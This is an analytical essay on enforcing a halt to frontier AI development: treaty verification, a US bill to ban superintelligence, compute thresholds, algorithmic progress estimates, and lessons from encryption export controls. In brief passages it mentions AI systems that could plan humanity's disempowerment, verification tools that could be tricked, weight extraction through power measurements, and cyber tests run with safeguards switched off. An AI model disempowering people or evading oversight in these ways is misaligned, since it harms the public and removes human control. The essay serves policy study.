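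| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Code, research plans, unpublished papers, work devices, chip designs | Employees, and companies with trade secrets |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Training code and data, users' questions, the models' answers | Chip owners and everyone who uses their models |
| Keeping dangerous AI and methods from spreading | 3 | Models' abilities, training data, company security | Mainly AI developers |

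Scher would reward whistleblowers who expose secret projects. The US financial regulator already pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families and would void any contract that forbids them to speak. These measures intrude on few people because the informant already knows about the violation.

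Scher favours having an AI system read declared organisations' code. The system could tell inspectors only that a program contained a new training method, without showing them the program. Inspectors would still have to check that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Requiring researchers to register their plans in advance would mostly prevent accidents. Like the NSA's screening of grant applications, it would miss results that researchers had not foreseen.

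Reading users' questions to AI models would affect the most people. Scher includes it because a sufficiently capable model could do forbidden research itself. Companies already scan conversations for attempts to make weapons, so scanning for AI research too would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every conversation would be much harder.

The treaty's biggest gap is small experiments, which its inspectors would not normally see. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, but the treaty's supervision begins at twice that number. Measured in total operations, the amount needed was about 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of what would require approval.

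Inspectors who miss a secret experiment might still see its results. A new method is most valuable in a large training run, and large clusters are the easiest to supervise. If inspectors check every substantial run for unfamiliar methods, someone who makes a discovery in secret cannot openly use it at scale. This is among the most useful ideas in the catalogue because it does not depend on detecting the experiment. It fails if a government that experiments in a small secret data centre also has a large one, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

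The law would also discourage people whom inspectors never see. If it cut frontier research to 1–10% of its former level, as Scher guesses, and methods improved in proportion to effort, a threefold gain that used to take one year would take ten years at 10% and a century at 1%. Real progress is not that regular, and the people who carried on might be unusually able or have a government's support. The guess also concerns people's willingness to break the law, but Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, and a secret project could copy those systems.

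### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill's other sponsor is Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

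*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, gives two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broad for a definition of superintelligence, since a system need only equal people to meet it. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a common term for roughly human-level AI.

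The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

Officials can apply a test based on abilities only after somebody has built the model, a drawback that Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid. The bill is meant to apply earlier, so it lists six "precursor" traits. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The article points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to do this, so the bill would seem to outlaw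 models already in use.

The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities suggests the sponsors expect some existing models to remain in modified form. But the word "possess" would extend the law much further than the draft treaty, which lets people keep the models they have. If an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 had one of the traits, anyone with a copy on a hard drive would be breaking the law. Like the record companies, the authorities would then have far too many holders to find, though they could still concentrate on the few with enough chips to run the model well.

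Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," losing their legal existence. That would threaten even a company that could treat a very large fine as a business cost. However, the summary applies this penalty to violations of both the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so a company that had already broken the pause would, like Stigler's thief, have little more to lose by going further.

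The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. Unlike in the ElcomSoft case, prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer meant to break the law.

American law would not bind foreign developers. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a British bill also sought a ban. Britain has less leverage on its own, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. It could regulate Google DeepMind's staff in London, but Google could move their work to another country.

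Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the American bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and thought some Republicans might support it. A narrower ban would threaten fewer existing products, but to enforce it officials would need to know what AI systems were doing inside companies' laboratories.

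Sanders had earlier proposed a measure that would have been much easier to enforce. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), a March bill, would have stopped new construction until Congress passed an AI safety law. Inspectors could have enforced it by looking at building sites. It would not have covered chips already in operation, so companies could have kept using them to train new models.

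### Countries that refuse or leave

The main incentive to join the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is access to chips. Members could buy and use them under supervision, and would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. Non-members could still rent supervised chips over the internet, though members could withdraw that access too. A country that tried to build its own forbidden systems would face sanctions and visa bans.

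If those failed, members could take "protective actions," which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The precedents in the draft are Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A country that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

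None of the attempts to suppress software was backed by a comparable threat of military force. Officials could not have eliminated PGP by bombing any site, but a large data centre is a fixed target. The threat is less credible against countries with nuclear weapons, which include China and the United States, the most likely places for a forbidden project.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not stop a determined government, since sanctions did not stop North Korea. They suggest a stronger option in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

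Destroying the chips and factories from the start would be safer in one respect, because a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them, whereas with existing chips it could begin prohibited AI development at once. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using current AI.

### Whole laboratories and layers of checks

Inspectors could supervise whole laboratories, rather than relying mainly on chips, by combining several of the mechanisms that Scher lists. Full-time auditors would work inside the organisation, software would record activity on employees' work devices, and staff in the most sensitive roles would work in secure rooms without their phones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

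Auditors inspecting whole laboratories could notice small experiments that counting chips would miss, and could ask people what they were doing. This method would suit the handful of well-known AI companies. But the auditors would learn valuable trade secrets, and a former AI laboratory full of foreign inspectors might lose its best staff. The method also would not cover undeclared laboratories.

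Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using several kinds of evidence so that a failure in one does not ruin the whole system. They describe six layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like electricity use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
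- national intelligence agencies

The benefit of using several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of the six had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and all were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. With three independent layers, it would be 88%. But the last three layers all depend partly on what people in the project reveal, so a small, loyal team could defeat them together. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent," which is probably more accurate for the technical ones.

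Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, while governments could start using the other three layers with little preparation. Their plan also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This spares small users from inspection, but it misses projects that exceed the treaty's limit of 16 chips and use fewer than thousands.

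### Civil liberties, self-policing and trust

The treaty would give governments lists of AI researchers, access to private training data and central control over much of the world's computing. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse all of this. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

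That reply is weaker than it looks, because the dictatorship Scher and colleagues warn about would require developers to learn how to make a superintelligence obey someone, and they think developers are unlikely to do so in time. Their stronger argument is the risk of extinction. Preventing it would justify a considerable loss of privacy for anyone who thinks extinction is likely, but people who consider it remote have little reason to accept that loss. Scher offers more practical protection by favouring automatic checks that pass only suspicious results to a human, and warns that without safeguards the same tools could be used for political repression.

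Another objection is that each government would enforce the research ban on its own citizens and might do so weakly, as happened in Fuzhou with China's ban on Bitcoin mining. To address this, the treaty would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. Scher suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. These measures would make it harder for officials to protect a favoured company, but a government running a secret project could warn its staff before anyone arrived.

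Rival governments would also suspect each other of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that the United States and China both receive all the inspectors' information and keep using their own spies and satellites. A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to open it.

A serious flaw in the draft treaty's surprise inspections is that each one needs the agreement of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist of only the United States and China. The draft lets a country under suspicion vote, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever used it.

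Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear cases. But a government might also use a veto to protect military secrets, and its rival would have to decide which explanation to believe before risking sanctions or an attack.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough to sign. They suggested starting with hotlines between officials, confidential reports on important AI systems, and advance notice of very large training runs, none of which would require either country to stop anything.

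## 2018–2026: The argument over whether the software record applies to AI

People who doubt that governments can control AI often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) notes that AI and cryptography both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. It predicted that governments would seek similar controls for AI and advised them to avoid such controls, or at least to pursue them "very cautiously." Supporters of a halt answer that enforcement would be different for AI, citing the scarce chips, the small number of people who can do the work, the fact that the forbidden models do not exist yet, and the scale of the danger.

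### Who draws which lesson

Brundage and colleagues doubted that limits on the spread of code would keep AI from malicious users, since some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. But they suggested investigating whether governments could monitor computing hardware, as they already monitor fissile material. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected controls on general-purpose AI software to fail and controls on chipmaking equipment to work. It also warned that restricting chips before equipment would push other countries to build their own chip industries. The United States began restricting both chips and equipment in October 2022.

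In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Aitel, who founded a computer security company, objected to a January 2020 rule that required a licence to export certain software for training neural networks to recognise objects in aerial images. Nearly the same program could work on medical scans or game graphics, and Aitel argued that controlling one use of a technology achieves less when the technology has many other uses. This is a strong argument against banning particular uses of general-purpose models, but a weaker one against limiting training compute, because Aitel also thinks that good export controls set a number that companies can check.

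The American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 revived the comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and that open-weight models raise the same problem. They also compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterward could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, although most of Europe was allied with the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template." They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised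 it as free of borders.

These critics are writing about a government that denies others a technology while its own companies keep improving it. A halt would also bind the country that proposed it, so other governments would have less reason to build a substitute, provided they believed that everyone had stopped. Copying would remain a problem. "Failed" is too strong a word for the encryption controls, which probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by several years. Many advocates of a halt would be content with a delay that long.

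### Scarce chips and algorithmic progress

PGP ran on any home computer, while frontier training takes thousands of chips that very few companies can make. This is the best-supported of the claimed differences, but it shrinks as developers learn to train equally good models with less computation. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the speed of this progress using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their central estimate, that developers could match earlier performance with half the compute after about 8.4 months. The uncertainty is wide, with a 95% confidence interval running from 4.5 months to 14.3.

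A fixed limit on training compute therefore weakens over time. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, and the limit starts out *m* times too low for a certain model, developers can legally train an equivalent after

*h* × log₂ *m* months.

The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is a hundred times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. If *h* is 8.4 months, a run at the treaty's limit could match one of today's largest after 6.64 halvings, or about 56 months.

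Other researchers report very different rates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for an improvement of only about 2.1 times a year over the same period. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at 1.6 times when training data and model size stay the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about six times, by Ho and others. The highest figure is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

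| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches one of 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 9.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 4.7 years |
| Newer estimate in *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 60× | 1.1 years |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 60-fold figure comes from finding, for each level of ability, the model that reached it with the least training compute. It describes how quickly developers catch up with existing models, which they can do partly by training on those models' answers. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60 was too high but that three was too low for catching up. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to learn from, so the lower rates are probably a better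 guide to how long a halt could prevent the first dangerous model. The higher rates are a better guide to how quickly others could reproduce it. All the estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change them by close to a factor of ten.

### Would a compute limit slow the research too?

Gundlach and colleagues offer some hope to supporters of a limit. They removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform as well. Together, the innovations made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older kind of neural network, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. They then trained models of several sizes and found that the main advance, a design called the transformer, helped more as the amount of computation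 grew. They extrapolate that progress from 2012 to 2023 improved efficiency by a factor of 3,360 at the scale typical of 2023, but perhaps only 20 for a tiny training run of 10^16 FLOP. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers could not use or recognise methods that help only at large scale.

This would help the draft treaty less than it might seem, because the treaty's upper limit is a hundred million times larger than that tiny run and about 77 times larger than the scale Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023. Someone training at the legal limit would get most of the benefit of existing methods and miss only those that need even more computation to be useful. The extrapolation also starts from very small models, with at most 29 million weights.

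Later studies disagree about how far the finding applies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether extra compute had become more valuable since late 2022, as it should if newer methods favour large runs. Every estimate was in that direction, but none was statistically significant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were building ever larger models. If so, a compute limit would give them a reason to look for methods that work on small models, and progress below the limit could speed up. This would be displacement, like the move from Napster to programs without a central index.

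Some of the progress may come from data rather than algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments. The simplest reading of their results, which they qualify, is that most of the improvement came from better selection and cleaning of text. A ban on research into algorithms would not cover this work, and a cleaned dataset is a file that anyone can copy. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that small developers eventually catch up unless the progress they share with the rest of the field stops completely, though company secrecy could slow them down a lot. Scarce chips therefore give a halt several years that encryption controls never had, but the halt can last longer than that only if restrictions on research also work.

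### More chips in more places

The hardware advantage could also shrink without better algorithms. Barnett observes that most AI computing capacity is still in a few large data centres, but that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly through legal sales and smuggling. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, which splits one training run among separate sites. If a hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each could work together without losing speed, they would reach the draft treaty's upper limit in about a week, whereas one such cluster would need two years. Real networks would slow them down, and Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Checking traffic would bring back the kind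 of network surveillance that focusing on chips was supposed to avoid.

Barnett worries more about automated research, because companies are trying to build models that can do AI research. Such a model could improve training methods while running on far fewer chips than were used to train it, and rules that track human researchers would not affect it.

Barnett wants governments to prepare for a halt, and the claim that time to do so is running out is a convenient argument for acting soon. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. But the recommended first steps would cost little compared with a halt. Chipmakers would build location reporting into new chips, and small customers would rent computing power instead of buying hardware.

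### The people who can do the work

Few people and companies can build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked general-purpose models come from there. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

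But encryption also depended on a few companies. Microsoft and Netscape supplied millions of people with weak encryption, and the controls worked until such companies turned against them. The small number of AI companies therefore makes AI more like encryption in the years when the controls worked.

Skilled people are also harder to keep in a country than machines, as Britain found when it tried to stop both from leaving during the Industrial Revolution. Customs officers could find a spinning machine in a ship's hold, but a mechanic who had worked on one looked like any other passenger. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789 and built water-powered spinning machines in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on artisans leaving in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. *Explosive growth from AI automation* treats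 the bans as a failure, although nobody can observe how fast the technology would have spread without them.

Britain was trying to keep an advantage over rivals who welcomed its workers, but if the United States and China both joined a halt, a researcher who wanted to continue would find few countries with enough chips. An American rule that only shut out foreigners would come much closer to repeating Britain's mistake. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, and up to 70% of technical staff at leading companies are foreign-born. Many of them could take their knowledge to another employer. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

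### Banning a model that does not exist yet

Record companies and the opponents of DeCSS were chasing copies that people already had. A halt would have the advantage of starting before anyone had a copy of the forbidden model. Starting early is not always enough. The NSA tried to restrict cryptography before civilians had much encryption software, but Diffie and Hellman had already published the central idea. Researchers have likewise published most of the basic methods for training language models.

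Tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 give some idea of how much capability is already publicly available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an evaluation in which British and American government institutes gave the model 41 tasks in exploiting browser flaws. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated break-in to a company network, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have been able to do less with them. A halt that month would have left the public with a fairly capable hacking tool and kept better ones on company servers.

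This advantage would last only until somebody successfully broke the ban. Barnett expects a dangerous model to run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, so enforcers would have to watch small computers as well as large data centres. They could not rely on the developer's promise to delete the model, because the developer might already have extracted the weights, even from secure chips, by measuring physical signals such as power use. After one such breach, the authorities would be in much the same position as the record companies after Napster, but with far more at stake.

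### How long fear can sustain a ban

Officials defended encryption controls by pointing to terrorists and drug dealers, but they lost to businesses that wanted to sell online. Supporters of an AI halt hope that the fear of extinction will be more persuasive. Barnett argues that leaders who feared AI enough to stop their own companies would probably also be willing to punish other countries. The American and Soviet governments accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they deeply distrusted each other. Within the AI industry, Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 report who now heads Anthropic, endorsed compulsory testing in June 2026, with government power to block unsafe releases, though this is far short of supporting a halt.

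Businesses also have much more to lose than they did in the 1990s. Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest technology companies at roughly $725 billion for 2026. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that the possible economic gains far exceed those of any other recent innovation, which would give companies and governments strong reasons to evade or repeal a ban. It therefore predicts that AI regulation will work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it, but it says that large, visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into action.

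A halt may be hardest to sustain several years after it begins, because if it works, nothing terrible happens, and voters may start to think the danger was exaggerated. Letting people keep existing models should help, because they would lose only improvements they had never used, unlike the customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026.

China's attitude is uncertain. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that Beijing is not racing ahead regardless of the consequences. They point out that more than 700 generative AI models had gone through its compulsory security assessment by the end of 2025, and that it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. But they acknowledge that China may have turned down the H200 to help its own chipmakers. A country can also review models before release while building more powerful ones.

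### Restrictions that nobody remembers

Both sides argue from the cases they have heard of, which are not a fair sample. Thousands of patent secrecy orders were in force in the 1970s, but the public debate concerned two that inventors fought. A restriction that works may leave nothing to report except an abandoned project or an unpublished paper. Suppose governments tried 100 restrictions and half worked. If 80% of the failures became widely known but only 20% of the successes did, people would hear of 40 failures and 10 successes, and would think restrictions fail four times out of five.

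Some failures stay hidden too. Spies do not announce the secrets they steal, and one index showed no Bitcoin mining in China when much of it had probably continued. For software, the bias still seems likely to exaggerate failure, because pirates and activists publish their copies.

Choosing only software cases has a similar effect, since it leaves out technologies that are harder to copy. Brundage and colleagues mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists backed a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments while they worked out how to contain the organisms safely. Regulation followed, but those scientists restrained themselves, so the case offers little guidance on stopping people who want to continue. *Explosive growth from AI automation* notes that hardly any past technology promised to raise output tenfold, so the British machinery bans are one of the few comparisons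 on that scale.

Aitel called for a study of which earlier technology controls had worked, to be done before governments wrote new ones for AI. Brundage and colleagues had listed much the same question for future research in 2018. To avoid the bias, such a study would have to start with a complete list, such as every secrecy order issued in a given decade, and find out what happened to each invention.
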